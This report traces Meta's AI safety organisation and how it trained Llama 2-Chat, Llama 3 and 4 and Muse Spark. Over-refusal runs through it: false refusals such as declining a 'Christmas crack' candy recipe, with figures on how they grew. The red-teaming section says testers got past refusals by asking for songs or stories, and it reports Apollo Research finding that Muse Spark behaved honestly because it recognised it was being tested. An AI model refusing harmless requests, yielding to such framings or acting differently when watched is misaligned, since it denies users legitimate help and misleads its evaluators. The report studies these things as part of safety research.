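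FAIR continued to do research that Meta could use in its products. Joelle Pineau, who led the lab from early 2023, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Connections Through Open Research* that its purpose was to find technology that would make products "better, more engaging, and safer". Her teams studied images, speech, robotics and memory as well as language. They published nearly all their research and worked closely with product teams.

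Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that GenAI had developed Llama 2, 3 and 4, and that his own part in the first LLaMA had been "very indirect", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*. He had a reason to distance himself from Llama, because Llama 4 had disappointed many people, but the affiliation on the Llama 2 paper supports him. An April 2025 Bloomberg article in the South China Morning Post still listed Llama among FAIR's projects, which fits poorly with both LeCun's account and the paper.

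FAIR's leaders had more influence over how Meta released Llama 2 than over its training. Fortune (2024) reports that LeCun and Pineau wanted to let almost anyone use and modify the model. They thought outside developers would improve it faster and at lower cost. Pineau and several other researchers also reviewed the Llama 2 paper before publication. The release policy affected safety because a developer who can modify a chatbot can also weaken its safety training. FAIR could therefore influence Llama 2's risks without setting the rewards or writing the instructions for raters.

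Anonymous sources gave The Wall Street Journal a less flattering account of FAIR's role. They said language-model researchers had struggled to get processors and engineering help before GenAI existed, partly because LeCun was unenthusiastic about the technology. They also said the company had let individual researchers use scarce computers for favorite projects. People competing for scarce processors have reasons to blame one another, but the sources' account is consistent with Taylor's recollection of a small team working on something the company did not value.

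Pineau and her colleagues focused their safety work mainly on harms they could already measure. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that FAIR worked on tests for bias and on watermarks to help people recognize AI-generated content. She warned that a model scoring 95 percent overall should not be released without checking how well it worked for different groups. She spent little time on existential risk, which she considered too hypothetical for good science, and did not see the long-term concerns of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team as her main job.

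In 2024, Meta moved FAIR under Cox, its head of products, which narrowed the separation between the lab and the product side. Maginative's *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure* says that Meta wanted research and product development to work together more closely. Google made the opposite change that October, putting its chatbot's product team under the head of its research lab.

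### The breakup of the Responsible AI team

In November 2023, nine months after creating GenAI, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had helped design Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of the team in 2018 to make the algorithm spread less disinformation, hate speech and other divisive material. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, reports in 2020 said that Facebook's leaders had blocked efforts to reduce extreme content for fear of losing profits. Candela left in 2021.

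The team had already shrunk by the time Meta dissolved it, because some members had lost their jobs earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Meta moved most of the remaining members to GenAI and the rest to AI infrastructure, which builds the systems that AI products run on. Verdict and TechTarget, which both drew on a report by The Information, do not say how many people moved, so GenAI may have gained a sizable safety group or only a handful of people.

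Meta said it wanted these employees closer to the development of its main products and technologies. A spokesperson promised that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company and that the move would help the work grow. Computing's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* described the decision as sensible, though suspicious at first glance. It compared the change to the software development practice of addressing security early, when faults are easier to fix, instead of leaving it to a check at the end.

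The comparison applies well to preference training, because if developers discover a bias just before release, they may have to collect new ratings and repeat part of the training. Google gave a similar reason five months later when it moved its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind.

Kashyap Kompella, an analyst at RPA2AI Research, agreed that ethics specialists and engineers could learn from working together, but told TechTarget that a company also needs a separate group to oversee risk, legal duties and compliance. This is the most persuasive criticism of Meta's decision, because a specialist in GenAI could help to improve Llama but would have the same managers as the people trying to release it. A specialist who disagreed with them could no longer appeal to the head of an independent Responsible AI team.

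Alan Pelz-Sharpe of the research firm Deep Analysis was more pessimistic. He argued that the rush to profit would prevail unless someone policed AI firmly, because making systems truly safe takes time and money. Michael Bennett, who led responsible-AI work at Northeastern University, suggested that Meta might have broken up the team for business reasons, such as the team contributing too little to revenue or Meta expecting new laws to matter more than advice from its own ethicists. Both men were outside observers, and neither claimed to know why Meta had acted.

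### Did the Responsible AI team train Llama?

There is no good evidence that the team took part in preference training. It had few opportunities before ChatGPT, since Meta used no preference training for BlenderBot 3 and little beyond text prediction for LLaMA. Galactica Instruct and Llama 2 came later. If Scialom is right that Galactica Instruct was Meta's first RLHF annotation project, the team had less than a year to take part before the breakup.

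The Responsible AI team was also outside GenAI. Meta had moved it to Social Impact in 2022, and its members joined GenAI only when the team dissolved. In the credits for Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues name GenAI's executives, 15 people who organized the ratings, and 21 who organized red teaming, but they do not credit a Responsible AI team. They thank legal, policy and privacy staff for guidance on the release, which suggests that at least some of these employees became involved after the main training decisions.

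Individual members of Responsible AI could still have contributed, because the credits for red teaming do not list each person's usual team. Four of the red-teaming organizers also co-wrote the paper, so red teaming and model development overlapped. Several other authors had experience with social harms. Eric Michael Smith, Melanie Kambadur and Adina Williams had all published research on finding bias in language models, and Kambadur was one of the project's managers. GenAI therefore had people with relevant expertise before the breakup, whether or not they had belonged to Responsible AI.

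The breakup is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers lost influence over preference training. Most of the team may have moved closer to that work. But Meta did lose a separate group devoted to AI's social harms. Such a group could have compared chatbots with recommendation systems or objected to a risk that no product team wanted to take responsibility for. None of these accounts shows whether the group had the authority to stop a release.

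Meta also continued safety work on generative AI. In January 2024, it listed Purple Llama, a set of tools that help developers use generative models safely, among its latest innovations in the field (Meta, 2024). The tools were mainly for people building their own products with AI models, so they are not evidence of what former Responsible AI staff did in Llama's training.

### From GenAI to Meta Superintelligence Labs

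GenAI lost Zuckerberg's confidence after it released Llama 4 in April 2025. LeCun later said that the developers had "fudged" the results by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. According to his account in The Decoder, Zuckerberg was so upset that he "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". LeCun was leaving Meta at the time and disagreed with some of its new priorities, and others might describe Zuckerberg's reaction differently. But Meta did reorganize the group within weeks.

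In late May, Meta split GenAI into two teams. One took over the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other, AGI Foundations, took over the Llama models and work on reasoning, images and voice. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that Meta hoped smaller teams would move faster. FAIR stayed separate, though one of its multimedia teams joined AGI Foundations.

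The split separated the people who built the models from those who built the assistant, as Google had done until October 2024. It would have created the same difficulty with false refusals. The arrangement lasted about a month in that form.

On June 30, Zuckerberg placed Meta's AI teams under a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). He appointed Alexandr Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer, Fortune (2025) reported. Wang had founded Scale AI, which helped OpenAI find raters for InstructGPT. Soon afterward, Meta hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI as MSL's chief scientist. Zhao had helped build ChatGPT's first training pipeline, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*. Both therefore had long experience with the ratings and training methods that chatbots depend on.

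A unit called TBD Lab took over Meta's large language models. FAIR also became part of MSL, which ended its formal separation from product work. LeCun said at the VivaTech conference that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the Llama organization, but that it drew FAIR into short-term goals. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also objected to talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He and Pineau had been the most prominent advocates of FAIR's open research. Pineau announced her departure in April 2025, and LeCun announced his in November. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) describes his plans for his own company.

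Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) has features of both a research lab and a product group. Its name and much of its recruitment suggest research, but its models power an assistant in apps with billions of users. Google DeepMind reached a similar position by absorbing a product team. Meta first moved Llama away from its research lab and later put both under the same leadership.

People have kept moving between the competing labs. Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* reports that Denny Zhou, the founder of Gemini's reasoning team, had joined TBD Lab from Google. In August 2026, MSL hired Luke Metz, who had worked at OpenAI and Thinking Machines, another AI company, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Two weeks later, the researcher Andrew Tulloch was preparing to leave Meta. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed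 his departure until the company launched Muse, a new family of models and an assistant.

### Safety roles in 2026

Wang leads MSL, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*, so he is responsible for both the models and the staff who try to align them. Felix Binder, a member of MSL's alignment team, studies the "psychology" and character of models and wants to shape their values early enough that they last through later training. His profile at MATS, a program for AI safety researchers, also says that some of his work appears in the safety report for Muse Spark, a model Meta released in April 2026.

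This connects alignment research to model development more directly than anything in the credits for Llama 2. It resembles the work Google DeepMind calls Deep Alignment, a name Binder also uses for his own research stream. However, a researcher's description of his interests does not show how much of his work Meta has put into a finished model.

Summer Yue is another link between alignment and the business of collecting ratings. According to IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia, she ran safety and standards at Scale AI before becoming a director at MSL. IQ.wiki is a weak source for the details of her current job, and it does not establish that she controls post-training.

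Meta's policy staff also seem to have gained more direct influence on training. Meta explains in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it turned its trust-and-safety guidelines into testable principles, then trained Muse Spark on the reasons for those principles as well as the rules themselves. Previously, developers had taught models to refuse or redirect one kind of request at a time. Meta says its teams write the principles, test them on realistic cases and add filters for anything the model misses. It does not explain how alignment researchers and policy staff settle disagreements about the principles.

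At the same time, Meta published a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks and adds tests for whether people could lose control of a model. Meta promises to release a model only if it meets the framework's standards. Before Muse Spark's release, Meta's testers examined the model with and without safeguards and concluded that it lacked the autonomy to pose a serious risk of loss of control. The framework gives evaluators a formal place in the release process, but Meta still writes the standards and decides whether a model meets them.

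AI agents can take actions for users as well as answer questions, which has created another kind of safety work. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* describes an extensive effort to make an agent called Hatch safe before its release. In June 2026, Meta also hired three founders of Virtue AI and other members of its team. Virtue AI built automated red-teaming tools and filters that monitor running agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) and Wallstreetcn. One founder, the computer-security researcher Dawn Song, became a vice president of AI research at MSL.

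Four months later, Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI employees go. Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). The Virtue AI employees specialized in protecting agents from misuse, so their departure probably affects testing and security more than preference training. It also leaves more of the testing and security work to MSL's remaining safety staff as Meta prepares to give its assistants more freedom to act.

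## How did Meta's product group train Llama to be both helpful and safe?

GenAI trained Llama 2-Chat with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. When an answer looked dangerous, the safety score could override the helpfulness score. GenAI released the model in July 2023 with a long technical account of the training. Meta later moved to simpler preference methods, relied more on separate filters, and tried to make its models refuse less often. It has disclosed much less about how it trains its 2026 models.

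### Collecting the comparisons

GenAI first trained Llama on example answers, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. Public datasets contained millions, but many were poor or too similar to one another, so Touvron and colleagues set them aside and paid vendors for better ones, stopping at 27,540. After a close check of 180 examples showed that the model's answers were often as good as those the raters wrote, the team decided to have raters spend more of their time comparing answers.

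Thomas Scialom's team had been unsure how many ratings it would need, and collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model and chose between them. The rater also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

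Raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, under different instructions. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer, picked the safer of two answers, and marked whether each was safe. In 18 percent of the pairs, only the chosen answer was safe. Both were safe in 47 percent and neither in 35 percent, so raters often had to pick the less harmful of two bad answers. The team trained the safety model without any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

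### Two reward models

Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful, since they give the user what he asked for. Touvron and colleagues feared that such cases would confuse a single reward model, so they trained two, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both started from versions of the chatbot, so they had the same knowledge as the model they scored. A reward model with less knowledge might have rewarded confident falsehoods.

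GenAI also adapted the usual pairwise loss to make use of the four-step scale. It subtracted a margin, $m$, from the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. If the rater called the answer "significantly better", the margin $m$ is 1 and the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes harder to widen the gap. The margin was 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better", and zero for pairs the rater could hardly tell apart. The team also tried margins three times as large.

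Adding margins improved accuracy only slightly. When the rater judged one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed 79.1 percent of the time without a margin, 80.4 percent with the smaller margins and 80.7 percent with the larger ones. The larger margins also made the scores more extreme, which can disrupt reinforcement learning. Training the safety model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, as well as to rank pairs, did more for safety. It raised the share of unsafe answers the model caught at a cutoff of 0.5 from 73 to 90.4 percent.

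Each model agreed with raters more often than the other did on its own kind of comparison, but the gap was much larger for helpfulness. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with raters 64.5 percent of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8 percent. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed 63.2 percent of the time and the safety model only 56.2 percent. This is a good reason not to use a safety model to judge ordinary answers, but it does not prove that Meta needed two models, because the team reports no test of a single model trained to do both jobs.

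### The rule that picks the score

DeepMind had added Sparrow's preference and rule scores together. GenAI used only one of its two scores for each answer:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or if } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers. It scored answers to those prompts only on safety, and answers to all other prompts on helpfulness unless their safety score fell below 0.15.

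Touvron and colleagues illustrated a different experiment by publishing scores for several answers to a user who wanted "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The scores also show how the rule works.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Result if untagged | Result if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about someone's mother's weight | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joke about wrinkles, with a reminder to be kind | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
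| Refusal, with advice on gentler humor | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

The joke about the mother scores higher than the refusal on helpfulness, 0.65 to 0.38. But its safety score is 0.05, which is below the 0.15 threshold, so the rule uses that score instead of 0.65 and the refusal wins. Under a weighted average, the joke would have won if helpfulness had more than about 77 percent of the weight, whereas under Meta's rule, making the joke funnier would not raise its score while its safety score stayed below 0.15.

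The joke about wrinkles just clears the threshold. If the prompt has no tag, the joke scores 0.66 and the refusal 0.38. If the prompt is tagged, the joke scores 0.18 and the refusal 0.93. Whoever tags the prompts can therefore determine whether the model learns to joke or refuse in response to the same request.

The 0.15 threshold also matters. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers that scored below it were unsafe, but only 55 percent of the unsafe answers scored that low. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers but also penalized more harmless ones. Safety researchers would have good reason to want a say in this choice, but the team does not report who made it.

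GenAI then converted the result to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. The joke's 0.05 becomes −2.9 and the refusal's 0.38 becomes −0.5. Finally, the team standardized these values and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Five rounds of training

GenAI trained five versions of the chatbot with RLHF. For the first four, it used rejection sampling, in which the largest model wrote several answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and developers trained both the largest model and the smaller ones to imitate it. The team added PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, only after the fourth version, and it describes the 0.15 rule as part of that stage.

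The team needed fresh comparisons in each round to keep the reward models accurate for the latest version's answers. Raters compared the new version with the previous one, which also let the team check progress. As the answers improved, raters increasingly struggled to say which was better.

The third version was worse at writing rhymes than earlier ones because the team had trained it only on answers from the version just before it. The team fixed this by adding the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data. They had noticed the problem by reading the poems. A model could presumably lose a safe behavior in the same way, and the loss could go unnoticed if nobody tested for it.

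For safety, raters first wrote a few thousand good answers to dangerous prompts. The model soon wrote more detailed safe answers than the average rater did, so the team switched to comparisons here too. The team then added context distillation, in which developers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous prompt, collect the model's answer, and train the model to give that answer without the instruction.

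GenAI got better safety scores from context distillation by matching the safety instruction to the type of risk. For misinformation, the instruction was to refute the false claim, give evidence and suggest further reading. But context distillation could make good answers worse. When a user asked whether the Republican Party's elephant meant that its members were fat and lazy, the original model's answer explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. With the safety instruction, the answer criticized stereotypes without explaining the elephant. The team therefore used context distillation only on dangerous prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

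### Red teaming

More than 350 people tried to make Llama 2-Chat produce unsafe responses. They included employees, contractors and outside vendors, and some were experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights or responsible AI. Each person worked in a group assigned to one type of risk or method of attack, and rated how dangerous the resulting conversations were.

The red teamers' reports describe faults that counting violations would not reveal. Some early versions of the model called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it. Red teamers often got around refusals by asking for a song or a story, or by phrasing a harmful request in positive, empowering language. Touvron and colleagues used data from these exercises to train both the chatbot and the reward models, so in this case red teamers influenced the training directly.

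The team measured progress by how many successful attacks each person found per hour. For the smallest model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. New versions also resisted, on average, 90 percent of the attacks that had worked in earlier exercises, but the developers had trained the model on data from those exercises. The hourly rate is better evidence because testers could try new attacks, though it could also fall if they ran out of ideas.

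Meta delayed the release of the 34-billion-parameter model, one of four sizes, because it had not had time to red-team the model sufficiently. This is a rare documented case of unfinished safety work delaying a release at Google or Meta.

### The human safety evaluation

For the final evaluation, raters judged answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, including 1,351 single questions and 623 longer conversations. They scored each answer from 1, for a severe violation, to 5, for a safe and very helpful answer. Three people rated each answer, and it counted as a violation if at least two gave it a 1 or a 2. The raters agreed closely on Llama 2-Chat's answers, with an average agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

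Llama 2-Chat broke the rules about as often as the best competing models, or less often. ChatGPT and the open model Falcon came next, followed by MPT and Vicuna, which were also open. Falcon did well partly because its answers were only a sentence or two long, which made them less likely to be harmful but also less helpful. All the models broke the rules more often in longer conversations. Llama 2-Chat did worst at avoiding unqualified advice, such as on medicine or finance, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer like "I am not a professional".

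Touvron and colleagues repeatedly warn against making too much of these results. The prompts cover only some of the possible dangers, and raters can disagree about the guidelines. Most importantly, the team judged every model by Meta's own content standards, which probably favored the model Meta had trained to follow them. The red team tested only answers in English, although it sometimes wrote prompts in other languages.

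In an automatic test, post-training also cut the share of toxic outputs from the largest model from 24.6 percent to 0.01 percent. The initial rate was so high partly because GenAI had chosen not to filter toxic text out of the original training data. It wanted the basic model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and found that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer safety examples later. This choice made post-training more important, and it left anyone who downloaded the basic model, which Meta released alongside the chatbot, without that protection.

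### More safety data and more false refusals

GenAI also tested how much safety data it needed. It kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of its roughly 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up at most about a tenth of the mixture.

Adding more safety data greatly improved the safety scores, especially for the worst answers, while the average helpfulness score hardly changed. The team suspects it already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and an average over ordinary questions can hide problems with the few harmless ones that sound dangerous.

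The team therefore counted false refusals separately. On ordinary prompts they were rare, rising from one to eight in roughly 16,000 answers as the share of safety data grew. On 210 harmless prompts that the team wrote to include alarming words, the rate rose from 15 to 27 percent. The model treated "Christmas crack", a kind of candy, as a drug and refused to give a recipe. It also refused to help a party host make "a bomb drink".

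The two sets of prompts support different conclusions about how much safety training reduced Llama's helpfulness. A typical user would almost never have gotten a false refusal, but someone who often asked about medicines, weapons in history or sexual health might have gotten many. A product manager looking at averages could easily decide that the problem was small, even though those users could reasonably decide that the chatbot was useless.

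### Who did the safety work?

The people who built the chatbot also organized most of its safety training. Touvron and colleagues write that they designed the instructions themselves, based on known weaknesses of language models. They divided the risks into crime, hateful or harmful behavior, and unqualified advice, and listed methods of attack such as role play, false premises and misspelling. They do not credit this work to a particular person or safety team.

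The credits name the red team's organizers but not their usual departments. Neither the credits nor the technical account shows whether a safety specialist could have insisted on a higher threshold or more safety data.

Llama 2-Chat is strong evidence that a product group can take safety training seriously, even under pressure to catch up with ChatGPT. GenAI trained a separate safety reward model, let its score override the helpfulness score, used red-team findings in training, and reported the resulting false refusals. As described, this safety program was more thorough than anything FAIR had attempted for the first LLaMA.

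GenAI may have been protecting Meta's reputation, especially after the reaction to Galactica. That would help explain why a product group might invest in safety, because a chatbot that embarrasses the company is a bad product. The motive is weaker for dangers that users and journalists would not notice. It is also unclear what a product group would do if safety work threatened an important deadline. Holding back the 34-billion-parameter model disrupted Meta's plans fairly little, since it could release one larger and two smaller models on schedule. It is also unclear from this case whether GenAI did better or worse than a research lab would have done with the same money.

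### Llama Guard

In December 2023, GenAI released Llama Guard, a model that checks other models' conversations. The team built it from the smallest version of Llama 2 (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023). A developer places it between the user and the chatbot, where it labels each message safe or unsafe and lists any rules the message breaks. It judges questions and answers separately. A harmless question can get an unsafe answer, as when a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo.

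Safety staff had a more visible part in this project than in Llama 2-Chat, and GenAI's testers had started to build a safety product of their own. Meta's in-house red team labeled all 13,997 prompt-answer pairs in the dataset. The prompts came from Anthropic's public data on harmful conversations, and one of Meta's models generated the answers. Eight of the paper's 11 authors had worked on Llama 2, five as co-authors and four as red-team organizers, with one person in both roles.

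The labels cover six types of harm, but very unevenly. About 3,900 prompts concern criminal planning and only 89 concern suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive.

Llama Guard takes its rules as part of its input, so a developer can remove a category or write a new one without retraining the model. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes left a category out of the rules and relabeled messages that violated only that category as safe, which taught the model to apply only the rules it was given. On two public tests, Llama Guard matched or beat existing moderation tools.

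Safety staff can change a filter without waiting for the next training run, and outside developers can loosen its rules or leave it out. But a filter doesn't remove the tension between safety and helpfulness. Suppose a chatbot gives 5 harmful answers to 100 dangerous prompts, and a filter catches 4 of them. If the filter also blocks 2 of every 100 harmless answers, users will see those as false refusals, on top of the chatbot's own.

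### Llama 3 and Llama 4

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta dropped PPO in favor of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the chatbot on the raters' comparisons without a reward model's scores:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

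According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Meta repeated a sequence of steps six times. It trained a reward model, which it now used only to select the best of several answers, then trained the chatbot to imitate the selected answers, and finished with direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO loss shrinks as the new model becomes more likely than the starting model to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

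This was simpler than the method for Llama 2, but it gave safety staff a different kind of control. DPO has no score that a developer could apply a threshold like 0.15 to, so the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the mix of comparisons in the training data, as it does with Gemini's reward model.

Models also took over more of the raters' work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes over 2.7 million artificial examples for programming alone. For languages other than English, people wrote only 2.4 percent of the example data. Training the largest model on its own programming answers did not help, and sometimes made it worse, until the developers ran the programs and kept only those that worked. Safety has no comparable test, so a model trained on its own judgments about harm could repeat its mistakes without anyone noticing.

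Meta now also tested routinely for false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports violation rates alongside false refusal rates, so Meta could not make a model look good simply by having it refuse more. Meta used borderline prompts to teach models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, and to test whether they could. The paper also compares results with and without Llama Guard.

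Extra safety training can easily make a model refuse too often. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment outside Meta that gave several models additional DPO training against jailbreaks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 became the safest, but also the most likely to refuse. With nearly 4,000 additional examples, it turned down more than 20 percent of requests in two tests of excessive refusal. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, at a similar size, changed little even with far more data, so safety staff can't assume that the amount of data that suits one model will suit another.

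Meta changed the order of training stages again for Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted in the reference page *Llama 4*, describes light training on example answers, then reinforcement learning on newly generated answers, then light DPO. Meta had concluded that too much of the first and last stages could "over-constrain the model". Google DeepMind's researchers later found that example answers largely determined Gemini's safety behavior. If the same were true of Llama, a lighter first stage would give safety staff less opportunity to shape the model there, so they would need more influence over the reinforcement learning.

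Meta also set out to reduce refusals on politics. According to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social issues, down from 7 percent. EMARKETER calls this removing guardrails, which is fair if the earlier refusals prevented harm. But many questions about taxes or immigration can be answered safely, and Meta was right to stop refusing those. The percentages do not show how many of the new answers were accurate or balanced.

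### The Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released Muse Spark, its first model family after Llama, in April 2026. Muse Spark works through a problem step by step before answering. Fortune (2026) reports that the public could use it only through Meta's assistant, and selected partners through a private preview, though Meta hoped to release later versions openly. Because the model ran on Meta's computers, users couldn't remove its filters, which made the filters more dependable.

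It also made the training harder to study. The Llama 2 paper gave the exact point at which a safety score took priority over helpfulness, but *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Muse Spark's training data and methods as undisclosed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* attributes the model's refusals of requests about biological and chemical weapons to filtering the original training data, safety-focused post-training, and guardrails around the finished system, so it is difficult to tell how much of the model's safety comes from preference training.

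Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. Before Meta added safeguards, its testers could not rule out a "high" risk that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. With the safeguards in place, the testers rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. That rating applies to a chat service run by Meta. If Meta released the model for anyone to download, it would have to assess the risk again, because people could leave out the filters.

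Meta now publishes more about testing than it did for Llama 2. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind the decision to launch and covers ordinary content safety and the model's behavior. But Apollo Research, an outside group that tested a version close to launch, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model it had examined. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it, so good results in such tests are weaker evidence of how it will behave in normal use.

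For the next version, released in July, evaluators checked whether the model's actions matched its stated beliefs and whether it would admit to earlier misbehavior. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also includes interviews with the model and its feedback on its training data. The interviews might help developers find problems they had not thought to test for, but a model's account of its training may just repeat what it has learned to say.

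The products have changed as well. In September, Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) to show users how far they could trust Meta's agent, also called Muse. It describes the agent's protections at length. A month later, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models yet, designed for agents that remember what matters to a user and keep working toward a goal. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the precautions for these agents. Agents make the raters' job harder. The people who trained Llama 2-Chat compared two answers on a screen, whereas someone judging an agent may have to check a long series of actions, any of which could do harm even if the final result looks fine.

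## Who writes the rules that raters apply?

A reward model is trained on the choices raters make under the guidelines, not on the guidelines themselves. The people who write the guidelines therefore decide much of what a chatbot is trained to do, even if they never work on the training code. At Google those people are mostly anonymous, though a product executive circulated one early set of rules. At Meta, legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the main rulebook, and court documents suggest that Mark Zuckerberg made the final decision on how strict the company's chatbots should be.

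### One question under two sets of guidelines

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes instructions that Google's contract raters followed that year. In one example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines classed the mistake as "minor in the context of answering the question".

Suppose raters compare that answer, which is long and detailed, with a shorter one that has no mistakes. Because the guidelines call the wrong date minor, 80 raters in 100 choose the detailed answer. Now suppose another company tells its raters that an answer with any false statement must lose to one without. Ten raters in 100 miss the mistake and still choose the detailed answer. If $p$ is the share of raters who choose it, the reward model's loss is lowest when

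$$r(x,y_{\text{detailed}}) - r(x,y_{\text{short}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap between the scores is then 1.39 at the first company and −2.20 at the second. Reinforcement learning would make the detailed answer more likely at one company and less likely at the other, although both used the same prompt, answers and method.

The strict rule could make a chatbot's answers short and vague, because an answer with few facts has few to get wrong. Alex Hanna, a former AI ethicist at Google, told Alba that the lenient rule was likely to produce tools that only look as if they get the details right. Her concern was reasonable, because specificity was one of the qualities Google's raters looked for, so an answer could gain by including a date and lose very little if the date was wrong.

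### The contractors who rated Bard

Thousands of workers at outside companies, including Appen and Accenture, reviewed answers for Google's AI products in 2023. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, and the deadline for a task could be as short as three minutes, which works out to 70 cents for a three-minute task at that wage.

The raters had six-point guidelines for helpfulness, which covered an answer's freshness, coherence and specificity. They also had to make sure the answer contained nothing harmful, offensive, overly sexual or misleading. They could use what they already knew or a quick web search to spot misleading content, and under the guidelines, they did not need "to perform a rigorous fact check".

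One example in the instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. In three minutes, a rater without medical training can see whether an answer cites a respectable source, but would find it much harder to check whether the dose suits a patient with kidney disease. Ratings made this way could teach a chatbot to cite sources well without making the doses it recommends more accurate.

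The deadline was in effect another rule, and Google may not have set it. Google told Alba that its suppliers employed the raters and decided their hours and tasks. Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, said software flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. If Google asks raters to look for misleading claims and a supplier sets the pace, neither company fully controls how carefully the raters check.

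Raters who doubted a rule could leave a comment on an individual task, but they had no other way to reach Google and didn't know where their feedback went. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT at least had a shared chat room. Hiding which model wrote an answer can make ratings fairer, but raters need to know the purpose of a task to apply the guidelines sensibly.

In May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to Congress that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The next month Appen dismissed six raters, citing business conditions. They filed a complaint alleging that Stackhouse's letter had led Appen to fire them for organizing. They got their jobs back before the end of the month.

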